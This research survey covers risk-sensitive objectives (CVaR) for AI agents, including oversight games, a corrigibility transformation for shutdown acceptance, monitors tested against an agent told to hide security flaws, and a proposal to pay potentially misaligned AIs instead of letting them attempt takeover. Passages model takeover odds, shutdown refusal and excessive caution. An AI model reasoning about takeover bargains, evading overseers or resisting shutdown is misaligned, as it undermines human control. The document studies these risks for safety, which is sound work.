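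The main theorem assumes that a single shared function tracks how each player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour, and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human cannot lose by it. The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, which makes the theorem almost trivial. Overman and Bayati's shared reward has a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. They proved that if a perfectly safe joint policy exists, the safe policy with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing by a safe change to their own behaviour.

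The first test used a grid where the original system had learned an efficient route before the researchers added lava. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The human could recognise danger but did not know the way, and corrected the system by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end both players were intervening at about 28% of steps.

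The second test used 144 tasks in which an AI assistant has unclear instructions. In one, it must give guests access to a smart lock without knowing exactly who is on the list. One copy of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent, and another played the human. On average, the agent asked the "human" at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the "human" oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

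These are good results for learning when to ask, but in both tests oversight prevented the immediate danger whenever the two players coordinated. Neither test included an overseer whose intervention could itself cause a disaster. The human also cannot intervene when the agent plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this design to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring, but it means that an agent with the wrong reasons faces no other check.

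The stability result would still hold if both players minimised the same CVaR, because neither could improve on a joint policy that is already the best for both. But under pure CVaR, the agent could bother the engineer repeatedly in a year without large losses and the objective would not change, unless the designer also gives some weight to the average loss.

The more serious problem arises if the agent uses CVaR and the human cares about the average, because they no longer share a reward. Overman and Bayati show that if the agent's and the human's values for every policy differ by at most δ, the human is sure to benefit only when the agent prefers playing to asking by more than 2δ. In the handover example, their values for asking differ by 44.86, so the agent would have to prefer playing by almost 90. It prefers playing by 20, and the human would have been better off if it had asked.

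### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) presents a three-step method that changes the reward instead of adding a layer. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction.

1. The designer gives the agent a free option to reject any shutdown or change of goal. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend effort on disabling the switch.
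2. For each action, the agent predicts how well it would do under its original goal if it used this option. It receives the prediction as an immediate reward, whether or not it actually rejects the change, and no later reward counts.
3. The designer adds a small bonus for accepting.

The agent then takes the same actions as before but accepts the change to collect the bonus. Hudson proved that this works, with no loss of performance until someone sends a correction. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, and the claim about performance also assumes that the rest of the world does not react to which goal the agent has. Blocking the signal must also leave the agent worse off, if only slightly. Otherwise, the agent may block it by accident or out of indifference.

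In one test, an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents trained with the transformation accepted a shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the grid and 92% in another, about as often as the signal occurred. Agents trained in four other ways, including one with a large reward for shutting down, accepted it in less than 10% of runs. In a second test, agents collected fruit and could receive a correction telling them to pick only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, agents trained with the transformation accepted about 98% of corrections, and agents trained with a large reward for accepting them did almost as well.

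These were small grids, and Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do permanent damage before anyone corrects it. The method also does not keep the human informed or make shutdown harmless. The predictions assume that the agent continues, so they leave out the consequences of an actual shutdown. A reservoir controller trained this way would accept being stopped during a flood but would have no reason to keep the water at a level where stopping is safe.

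This design probably combines with CVaR more easily than the others. With a fixed threshold and a running budget, as in the earlier method for static CVaR, the objective becomes an ordinary average that the agent can predict for each action. Nested CVaR also gives a prediction at every step. The bonus gives the agent its reason to accept, and it is the same whichever risk measure produced the prediction. Hudson notes that this reason remains even when the predictions are inaccurate.

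But the transformation affects only whether the agent accepts shutdowns and corrections, not its other choices, such as whether to ask for approval. In the first fallible-overseer example, a transformed CVaR agent would still shut itself down. In the second, it would still act alone, but it would now stop if the engineer told it to.

### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust how cautious the system is while it runs. The main agent gives each possible action a score. Several weaker overseers also score it, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from the ones they give a safe default, such as doing nothing. It multiplies this total by a weight w, subtracts the result from the agent's own score, and selects the action with the highest remainder.

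The weight changes after every decision. If r is the rate of violations that people are willing to accept, the rule is

new w = old w + η × (violation − r)

where η is a step size and the violation is a number from 0 to 1. A violation therefore makes the system more cautious, and each safe decision relaxes it slightly. After n decisions, the average violation is at most

r + ((w_safe − w_start)/η + 1)/n

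where w_safe is a weight high enough to force the safe default every time. The bound makes no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. It does require a default that is always available and never causes a violation, overseers whose scores can tell the default from other actions, and prompt information about what went wrong.

In one test, an AI agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 real programming tasks. Half of the time, the most thorough solution contained a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to hide. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers. With the target r set to 5%, the method let a flawed solution through in 5.0% of tasks and solved 14.3%, compared with 12.0% for the safe default alone. With no oversight, the agent solved 29.0% of the tasks, but 55.0% of its solutions were flawed. In a text-based adventure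 game with moral choices, the same target gave a violation rate of 6.2% after 100 steps.

The method fails on rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because it controls a long-run rate and learns from violations only after they happen. If the step size is 0.3, as in the programming test, and the weight must rise from 0 to 3 to be safe, the bound allows 11 full violations beyond the target rate. That may be tolerable for software but not for dam failures. There may also be no harmless default when a reservoir is flooding.

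A designer can combine this with CVaR in two ways. The simpler way is to have a controller trained on CVaR supply the main agent's scores. The bound holds wherever the scores come from, but it still covers only the rate of violations.

The other is to control the tail itself. The minimisation formula gives an upper limit on CVaR at any threshold t, so the designer can define the violation as the excess over t, divided by the largest possible excess. Suppose t is 10, the largest excess is 100 and the tail share is 5%. A target rate of 0.5% then limits the average excess to 0.5 and the long-run CVaR to 10 + 0.5/0.05 = 20, as long as the default never loses more than 10.

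The 11 extra violations still count. They raise the limit to 42 after 1,000 decisions and to about 22 after 10,000. A controller that decides once an hour would take nearly 14 months to make 10,000 decisions, and the CVaR would describe the worst hours rather than the worst years.

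## Training language models to be risk-averse

A reservoir controller has a written objective, and engineers can check its CVaR by running the policy in a simulator. Language models are harder to check because their training scores usually come from a second model that predicts human judgements, and because people use them in situations that nobody simulated. A language model may therefore end up with a different attitude to risk from the one its designer chose.

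Sometimes a model acquires an attitude to risk that nobody chose. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the models stayed cautious even when prompted to be less so. The training was presumably meant to prevent harmful answers, but it also changed the models' economic forecasts.

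### Fine-tuning with CVaR

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) deliberately tries to make language models cautious. It starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses to prompts, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each response is an episode. Training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.

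In one task, the model received the opening of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone, even if the opening was scathing. In two others, it had to continue internet text, some of it abusive, without being toxic. Automatic classifiers scored the continuations. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small and already old by 2024.

At each training step, the trainer collected responses to many different prompts, sorted them by score and kept only the worst. Like Greenberg and colleagues, Chaudhary and colleagues used the whole batch at first and then gradually reduced it to the target tail share. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic test prompts; higher scores are better.

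| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Online comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Provocative web text, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The risk-averse version did best every time, although the GPT-2 film-review scores varied a lot between the three training runs, and GPT-J had only one run. But it was slightly less fluent. Chaudhary and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which rises when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed set of positive human-written reviews. Perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Lowering the tail share from 40% to 20% raised both the average score and the perplexity.

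It is doubtful that these models learned the attitude CVaR describes. The procedure applies the ordinary RLHF update to the worst responses, comparing each with a learned estimate of its expected score instead of with the VaR. Tamar and colleagues had proved that ordinary training on the worst cases does not generally minimise CVaR. Chaudhary and colleagues also report that the risk-averse models scored better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, not just the worst. This could happen only if ordinary training had stopped short of the best possible average or the risk-averse models had drifted further from their starting point to earn higher scores. The tail also contained 20% to 40% of responses, so toxic responses that occur once in a thousand times would make up very little of it.

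Pooling responses to all prompts also affects which failures count toward the CVaR. In an invented example, a tenth of prompts are abusive and always produce a response with a loss of 10. The rest are ordinary and produce a loss of 5 one time in ten and no loss otherwise. If the tail is the worst 10% of responses, it contains only responses to abusive prompts. The CVaR is therefore 10, and eliminating every bad response to an ordinary prompt would not change it.

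*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. In the example this gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which would fall to 1 if the model stopped giving bad responses to ordinary prompts. A designer who wants to protect people asking ordinary questions should therefore prefer the separate calculation.

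Liu and colleagues also doubt that one tail share can suit every application and user, so they train a single model that accepts the tail share as a setting. They draw a random tail share for each training prompt, and a small extra network predicts the matching threshold in the minimisation formula. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model did about as well as models that were each trained for a single tail share. Building the setting into the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than stating the tail share in the prompt.

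### Learning from corrupted feedback

This training depends on human judgements, and CVaR can magnify errors in them. With a tail share α of 5%, an error confined to the tail can affect CVaR 20 times (1/α) as much as it affects the average.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, from September 2026, gives a guarantee that holds despite a limited number of false human judgements. After each episode, a person compares it with a fixed reference episode and says which is better. An adversary sees the answer and may reverse it, up to C times in K episodes. A false answer does the most damage when it concerns behaviour that earlier comparisons barely covered, so the algorithm gives such comparisons less weight. It sets the weight before receiving the answer, so the adversary cannot change the weight by reversing that answer.

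The guarantee limits the total shortfall in CVaR, compared with the best policy, over all K episodes. When the designer knows how the environment responds to actions, the limit grows in proportion to

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + d × C/(κα)

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is the lowest rate at which people's preferences respond to a difference in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest answers, and the second is the cost of the false ones. Reducing the tail share from 100% to 5% multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

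If all answers are honest, the upper bound on the average shortfall per episode falls towards zero as K grows. But if a constant 1% of answers are false, C grows along with K, and the second term keeps the bound above zero however much feedback the designer collects.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the designer knows an upper limit on C, and that all honest answers reflect the same underlying reward. Nobody has a complete list of the features that make a paragraph harmful, and honest people disagree about toxicity, so the guarantee does not apply directly to language models. The magnification by up to 1/α still applies because CVaR itself causes it.

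### Paying a misaligned system to cooperate

CVaR fine-tuning makes a model cautious about a score that the designer gives it. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a June 2026 report from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose instead that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources the systems themselves control, such as money and computing power.

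Training a model to be risk-averse is meant as a failsafe in case it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned system might try to seize power because it has little to lose. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money, within limits, on its own goals. But if the system is risk-neutral and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse system would accept far less. It would cooperate for pay, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because the human has useful information.

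The utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. **This α is not the tail share.** It is a coefficient of risk aversion, and raising it makes the system more cautious, whereas raising a tail share makes it less so. The function ranks gambles in the same way as the entropic risk measure with γ equal to this coefficient.

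In the main example, the coefficient is 0.01, so wealth of $100 has a utility of 0.63 and wealth of $500 has a utility of 0.993. Utility cannot exceed 1, so any amount of wealth beyond $500 adds less than 0.007.

Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of success and leaves the system with nothing if it fails. The system also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. The expected utility of a takeover is at most 0.5, so the system cooperates if

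0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.2. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. More generally, if p is the probability of being paid and q is the probability of a successful takeover, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)). Raising p to 90% reduces it to about $81.

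Making the system even more cautious would cause a different problem, because with a risk-aversion coefficient above about 0.072, it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating.

This risk aversion applies only to the system's own resources. Thornley and MacAskill compare such a system to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but has a bonus scheme that rewards taking risks with the fund's money. A reservoir controller trained this way could still be reckless about floods, so its designer would need to specify separately how it should treat other people's losses.

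### Why CVaR would not do the same job

Thornley and MacAskill prefer their utility function to rank-dependent attitudes, the family that includes CVaR. One reason is that their function has an upper limit, which CVaR lacks, and this limit stops a huge prize from outweighing a likely payment.

In the $394 example, a CVaR agent with a tail share of 49% or less would be indifferent between cooperation and takeover, because either choice leaves it with nothing in every tail outcome. Above 50%, the tail includes some successful takeovers, and a large enough prize will outweigh any fixed payment. At 60%, the payment would have to be about 91% of what a successful takeover would bring for the agent to cooperate. A small payment is enough only at tail shares between 49% and 50%.

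They also want trainers to be able to tell which choices to reward. With their utility function, adding the same independent gain or loss to every option never changes the ranking, even if the amount is uncertain, so a trainer can judge a choice without knowing what else the system owns or expects to receive. No other risk-averse attitude has this property. With CVaR, the ranking can change when the added amount is uncertain.

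Their remaining concern is that an intelligent system might reason its way out of risk aversion. Rank-dependent attitudes violate the independence axiom, which can expose an agent to money pumps, series of trades that are certain to leave it worse off. Repetition can also undermine caution. With a tail share of 50%, a CVaR agent would accept a certain loss of 0.7 to avoid one of the earlier coin flips, which has a CVaR of 1. Yet it would choose 20 flips together, with a static CVaR of 11.76, over a certain loss of 14. Many copies of a system might likewise agree to gambles that each would refuse alone. Under the proposed utility function, an agent that refuses each of several independent gambles also refuses the whole set.

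### When the deal fails

No payment is enough if the system considers a successful takeover at least as likely as being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may be true of extremely powerful systems. They hope to make deals with weaker ones first, paying them to reveal any misalignment and to help make later systems safe.

One of the plan's critics argued in an online discussion that a failed takeover would convince the public of the danger far better than a paid confession, and that a cautious system might wait until its chances improved. The critic concluded that systems that gamble early could be safer. Thornley replied that such systems would gamble only if they had a real chance of winning, that a failed attempt could look ambiguous, and that cautious systems could also do useful research for pay. The critic still thought risk-averse systems would probably be preferable if developers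 could choose.

Another objection is that when people cannot yet check a system's work, paying the system for a safety plan they like gives it a reason to write a persuasive plan instead of a sound one. Thornley proposes paying the basic wage whether or not people adopt the plan, and adding a bonus once they can judge it. If people need five years to judge the plan, the $394 becomes about $633. The system must also think that it is more likely to receive the bonus for good work than to get away with bad work or a takeover.

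The utility function also gives large losses extreme weight. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a system would give up an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units. It might therefore refuse a sensible instruction because of a tiny risk, and they advise against combining this attitude with an unrestricted goal such as maximising human welfare. Critics said that outsiders could exploit such a system with threats, and that it might come to see its developers as a threat to its wealth. Thornley replied that developers can watch the system more closely than outsiders, that any threat might be a test, and that the system would care mainly about its next $400 or so. These replies depend on developers keeping close control of the system and maintaining a good record of paying it.

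### From small gambles to astronomical stakes

Even if developers choose the right attitude to risk, they can't safely train a system on real chances to take over the world. They have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how risk aversion generalizes in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The options were "Cooperate", which gave a higher chance of a moderate prize, and "Rebel", which gave a lower chance of an enormous one.

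The July paper compares four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples of the right choice, and tie training adds examples in which two or three options are equally good. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse answers. Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs. The paper's figures differ slightly from those in a workshop abstract with the same title.

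| Method | Cooperate choices, July paper | Cooperate choices, workshop abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% | about 65% |
| Tie training | about 70% | about 67% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% | about 46% |
| Activation steering | 39% | poor on Qwen |

Training on such small prizes had a large effect, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. They also trained a reward model to score reasoning about the gambles. Recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it, and the reward model ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time.

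A model could score highly at these stakes without having learned the utility function. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a medium-stakes question from the same benchmark. One option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $28,000. The other has a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $890,000. With a coefficient of 0.01, the possible loss matters so much that the gains hardly affect the answer, so a model could get the question right just by choosing the option with the smaller chance of loss.

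Dhoot and colleagues tried to make a model risk-averse by describing the attitude instead of training on gambles. They wrote a list of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and put it in the prompt of one copy of the model. They then trained another copy to respond in the same way without the list. The training covered 960 open-ended situations and excluded choices between two options with stated probabilities.

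They tested the trained models on decisions in unfamiliar forms, such as decisions that came up inside a longer piece of work or used words like "likely" instead of numbers. With the best version of their method, two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on gambles. For two Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well or better. When models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a list, those trained on gambles often put everything on the risky option.

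The new method also had side effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. A designer who wants a particular attitude to risk therefore has to test for excessive caution and for changes in other attitudes.

### Relying on a learned attitude

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A system that cooperates 70% of the time would have only a 2.8% chance of cooperating in all of ten independent choices of this kind. To have a 99% chance of no rebellion in 1,000 such choices, it would have to cooperate 99.999% of the time. These figures are a rough guide, since real choices by copies of one model would not be independent.

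The training still helps on average. If every decision to rebel causes the same expected harm, raising cooperation from 2% to 70% reduces the average harm by about 69%. But a designer who judges the result by CVaR may see no improvement. Suppose half of all rebellions succeed and all successful ones are equally bad. Successful rebellions then fall from 49% of cases to 15%, but they still make up all of the worst 5% of cases, so the CVaR at that level is unchanged. It starts to fall only when the system cooperates more than 90% of the time. Until then, a designer who chose CVaR out of concern for the worst cases should set the system's access, monitoring and shutdown procedures as if this training had failed.

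## Whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should carry

Even if training reliably gives an artificial agent the attitude to risk its designer specifies, someone still has to decide which attitude that should be. The owner of a self-driving car may be more cautious than the company that made it, and a pedestrian may disagree with both. Thoma, whose examples of the car and the rescue centre appeared earlier, argues that the right attitude depends on whom the agent is deciding for, and that the agent's design must differ accordingly.

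### The moral proxy problem

Thoma starts from the premise that today's artificial agents are not morally responsible for what they do. An agent that makes a decision therefore acts as a "moral proxy" for some person or organisation. The moral proxy problem is to work out which one. It could be the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver or a local rescue coordinator, or someone who controls many agents at once, such as a manufacturer or a regulator.

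Choosing between an owner's viewpoint and a regulator's often makes little practical difference. If cars are safer when they all follow the same rules, each owner has a reason to accept those rules and will want much the same thing as a sensible regulator. Thoma therefore considers cases where one agent's decision has no effect on the others, and argues that the two viewpoints still differ when outcomes are uncertain.

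The next premise is that a reasonable individual may be risk-averse in a single choice. In the rescue case, Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in saving one person for certain rather than taking a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saving nobody. For readers who disagree, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three to 34%, at which the gamble still saves slightly more than one person on average.

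The remaining premise is that the same caution looks unreasonable when someone makes many such choices at once. A designer who programs the response to 100 independent cases can either save 100 people for certain or gamble in every case and save 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the gambles save fewer than 100 people at under 0.5%, and it is about 0.04%.

An agent that acts for an individual should therefore be free to be cautious, while an agent that acts for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each choice. Both positions are consistent, because the designer faces all 100 of these choices together and the individual does not. But the software can follow only one of them. Thoma adds that engineers who train agents to maximise an average score have, in effect, already chosen the designer's attitude to risk.

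### CVaR in one choice and in many

Over 100 independent rescues, the gambles save about 119 people on average in the worst 5% of outcomes, so a designer who applies a tail share of 5% to the total will gamble. The tail share at which the ranking switches falls from 75% for a single rescue to about 0.1% for 100. At a tail share of 5%, roughly 40 rescues are enough to make the designer gamble.

A designer can therefore keep CVaR, and even the same tail share, and still get the result that Thoma recommends for many choices by applying CVaR to the total instead of to each rescue. The earlier point about episode length applies here too, because whoever decides how many choices count as one episode also decides how cautious each choice will be.

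Thoma also considers 100,000 independent repetitions of the lane-changing case, in which staying has a 0.3% chance of killing one person and changing has a 0.1% chance of killing two. Staying in lane kills 300 people on average, and the total has about a 0.1% chance of being below 250. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, and the total has about a 0.7% chance of being above 250.

People's attitudes to risk are hard to describe with CVaR, even in the case of a single lane change. Someone who stays in lane would need a tail share below 0.2%. With that tail share, the same person would have to choose saving one life for certain over a 99.7% chance of saving a thousand. Hardly anyone would do that, so a single tail share probably describes the individuals Thoma has in mind poorly.

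### When copies share their faults

Thoma explicitly assumes that the repeated choices are independent. This is a fair approximation for human drivers, since one driver's misjudgement doesn't make another's much more likely. But copies of one policy share their software and training, so if one makes a mistake, the others may well make it too.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rescue software has a fault that makes every gamble fail, perhaps because it misjudges how fast teams can travel in snow. Without the fault, each gamble succeeds slightly more than half the time, so its overall chance of success is still 50%. The odds for a single rescue centre are therefore unchanged. For the designer, however, nobody is saved in a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes. The rest of that 5% still averages about 119 people saved, so the average over the whole 5% falls to about 95.

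For the cars, suppose there is a 1% chance that all of them misjudge the speed of traffic behind them, and that each lane change then has a 1% chance of causing a fatal crash. Again, the risk without the fault is slightly lower, so the overall chance stays at 0.1%. The table compares these invented examples with the independent cases, all at a tail share of 5%.

| Decision | CVaR of the cautious option | CVaR of the riskier option | Better option |
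|---|---|---|---|
| One rescue | 1 saved | 0 saved | cautious |
| 100 independent rescues | 100 saved | about 119 saved | riskier |
| 100 rescues, possible shared fault | 100 saved | about 95 saved | cautious |
| One car | 0.06 deaths | 0.04 deaths | change lanes |
| 100,000 independent cases | about 336 deaths | about 242 deaths | change lanes |
| 100,000 cases, possible shared fault | about 336 deaths | about 580 deaths | stay in lane |

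With the shared fault, a manufacturer that looks at the whole fleet is more cautious than one that looks at a single car, even though the tail share is the same. This is the opposite of the conflict Thoma describes.

A larger fleet does not help, because a shared fault leaves at least a 1% chance that the riskier option does worse, however many cases there are. If the cases were independent, that chance would shrink towards zero as their number grew. If all 100 gambles succeed or fail together, they amount to one gamble with 100 times the stakes, and the ranking again switches at 75%.

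How much this weakens the argument for risk neutrality depends on why the argument was convincing. Even with the shared fault, the rescue gambles do better than the certain option almost 99% of the time and save 150 people on average, and many people would still choose them. But a designer who is worried about the worst outcomes now has a reason for caution that does not arise when failures are independent. Acting on it requires an estimate of how often the copies fail together, which is difficult to make because a million trips with one version of the software are in some respects a single test.

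Agents can also affect one another without sharing a fault. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare this to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit, so cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. Large numbers of risk-tolerant agents in a market could put similar pressure on cautious people.

### Letting users choose

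A reader of an online summary by Thoma objected that if an individual may reasonably choose either option in the rescue case, a designer can't settle the choice by taking the individual's viewpoint. The designer could let each user choose instead. Some philosophers want self-driving cars to have adjustable ethics settings, and Thoma points out that their reasoning also supports adjustable risk settings. When reasonable people disagree, a state or company can stay neutral by letting each person decide.

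It is less clear that users have a right to an agent that carries their own attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a 2022 survey of the debate, Thoma describes two treatments for a fatal illness. One costs the patient two years of life for certain. The other has a 10% chance of costing 18 years and otherwise costs nothing. CVaR favours the certain loss at any tail share below 90%. Suppose a cautious patient would choose the certain loss, but the doctor chooses the gamble and it pays off. The patient has lost nothing if their caution was only a means of getting more years, but has lost something that mattered if they also valued not being exposed to the gamble. Thoma finds the case for deferring to people's attitudes much stronger on the second view, and philosophers have not settled which view is right.

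Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of product. A "proxy agent" represents its user, for example by writing emails in the user's name, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" only has to produce good results, so its developer can fix the attitude or let users choose from a short menu of attitudes. They model the menu on a table that an investment firm gives its customers. In a hypothetical record from 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a worst loss of 14%, and an aggressive one returned 10% with a worst loss of 44.4%. Experts had already excluded the extremes, so no portfolio was entirely in shares.

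Showing results in this way would probably work better than asking users for a tail share. A driver who lowered the share from 100% to 1% would reasonably expect a more cautious car, but in the lane-changing case the car's behavior wouldn't change until the share fell below 0.2%.

A more serious problem is that the user is often not the person at risk. Thoma accepts that stopping someone from harming others is not usually paternalism, and that complaints about paternalism assume the decision was the user's to make. Owners might also choose settings that favour themselves, even if they would all prefer that everyone chose more considerate ones. User settings therefore suit an investment assistant better than a car, and they do not suit a reservoir at all, because the households below a dam depend on the same gates and cannot each have their own tail share.

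### Defaulting to the most cautious reasonable attitude

Sometimes the agent has to act for people whose attitudes to risk it does not know. Buchak proposes a Risk Principle for such cases, which Weithman (2025) quotes in full in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's own attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

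Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive with the belts broken, but does not need permission to repair them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk. In Buchak's view, nobody can fault the driver for choosing the safer option.

Applying the principle to CVaR requires a limit on how small a reasonable tail share can be. If reasonable people's tail shares ranged from 10% to 100%, the default would be 10%, and the rescue centre would choose the certain rescue. But the car would still change lanes, so a default meant to protect cautious people would fail those who would stay in lane. Pure CVaR with a small tail share may also be unreasonable, since it ignores what happens in most cases. If so, a cautious default would have to be something like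 the mean-CVaR objective.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reject the claim that nobody can fault the safer choice. If a financial planner is more cautious than the client, the client misses a chance of higher returns, which is also a loss. Treating that loss as less serious than losing money already invested assumes a strong aversion to risk, which the principle was supposed to justify. They conclude that a developer has to compare the two kinds of harm directly, and that the developer's own attitude to risk will influence the result.

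Thoma's survey reports several more disagreements. Hecht argues that it can be right to take a risk for someone in poverty if it might lift them above the minimum for a decent life, whereas Jonker thinks that people's vulnerability is a strong reason for caution. Bovens thinks that a decision-maker may be more cautious for other people than for themselves, even when those people's wishes are known, which the Risk Principle does not allow. Ordinary behaviour does not settle the matter, since a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu found that people's decisions for others bear little relation to their predictions of what those others would choose. Whether people are more or less cautious for others than for themselves also varies with the setting.

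Buchak also uses the principle to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worse-off. Nebel (2020) replies in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that this extra weight can override what everyone wants. In Nebel's example, two plans each have two equally likely outcomes for Cat and Dan, and higher numbers mean more well-being.

| Plan | First outcome | Second outcome |
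|---|---|---|
| M | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 |
| N | Cat 32, Dan 28 | Cat 60, Dan 32 |

Cat and Dan both give three-quarters of the weight to their worse outcome and a quarter to their better one, which is the mean-CVaR objective with a tail share of 50% and λ = 0.5. Plan N scores higher than Plan M for both Cat (39 to 38) and Dan (29 to 26). If a planner applies the same weights first to the two people within each outcome, giving three-quarters to the worse-off person, and then to the two outcomes, giving three-quarters to the worse one, Plan M scores 32 and Plan N scores 31.5. The planner therefore chooses Plan M, although Cat and Dan both prefer Plan N.

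Nebel shows that if the planner instead evaluates each person's prospects first, the method can select a plan that is certain to produce a distribution that is worse by the method's own standard. Nebel argues that Buchak's reasoning leads to a version with both faults. These problems arise even though Cat and Dan have the same attitude to risk. Simon Blessenohl found a similar conflict when people's attitudes differ.

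None of this refutes the Risk Principle for a choice that affects one person. Weithman's objection doesn't refute it either, since it concerns Buchak's assumption that people choosing principles for society should act as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The replies do suggest that a public authority cannot simply take a cautious attitude suited to one person and apply it to a whole population's total loss. Mogensen also disputes that respect for other people's attitudes requires caution on behalf of future generations, which matters for a dam that will outlast its designers. Buchak (2026) has since presented a framework that connects taking risks for one person with sharing benefits and burdens among many, and covers both known and unknown attitudes.

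### Learning the attitude from people's choices

If the Risk Principle no longer applies once a person's attitude to risk is known, designers have a reason to find out that attitude. An agent could imitate its user's decisions, follow a description of the attitude in its prompt, or learn from choices between gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider these methods and find that the data are often the weak point, because people's answers to hypothetical gambles do not predict their real choices and different ways of asking give inconsistent results.

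The questions also have to involve risk. Between 2016 and 2020, MIT's Moral Machine website asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. As Thoma points out, its scenarios contained no uncertainty, so the answers cannot show how cautious people want a car to be.

Even real choices can be misleading, because a person may have one attitude to each decision and another to the combined result. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who approves of every safe investment that an AI system makes and ends up with far less money in retirement. If the investor is also anxious about being poor in old age, the system has followed their attitude to each investment but acted against their attitude to the overall result. Thoma's conflict between one choice and many arises here within a single life. The system cannot resolve it by collecting more choices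 of the same kind, so it would have to ask the investor about the overall result.

They also imagine a passenger who hates being late and a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to give the passenger the best chance of arriving on time. The car has correctly learned the passenger's caution, but only about lateness. Its designer also needs to know how the passenger weighs a late arrival against a crash, and other people on the road have a stake in that trade-off.

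### One level for everyone

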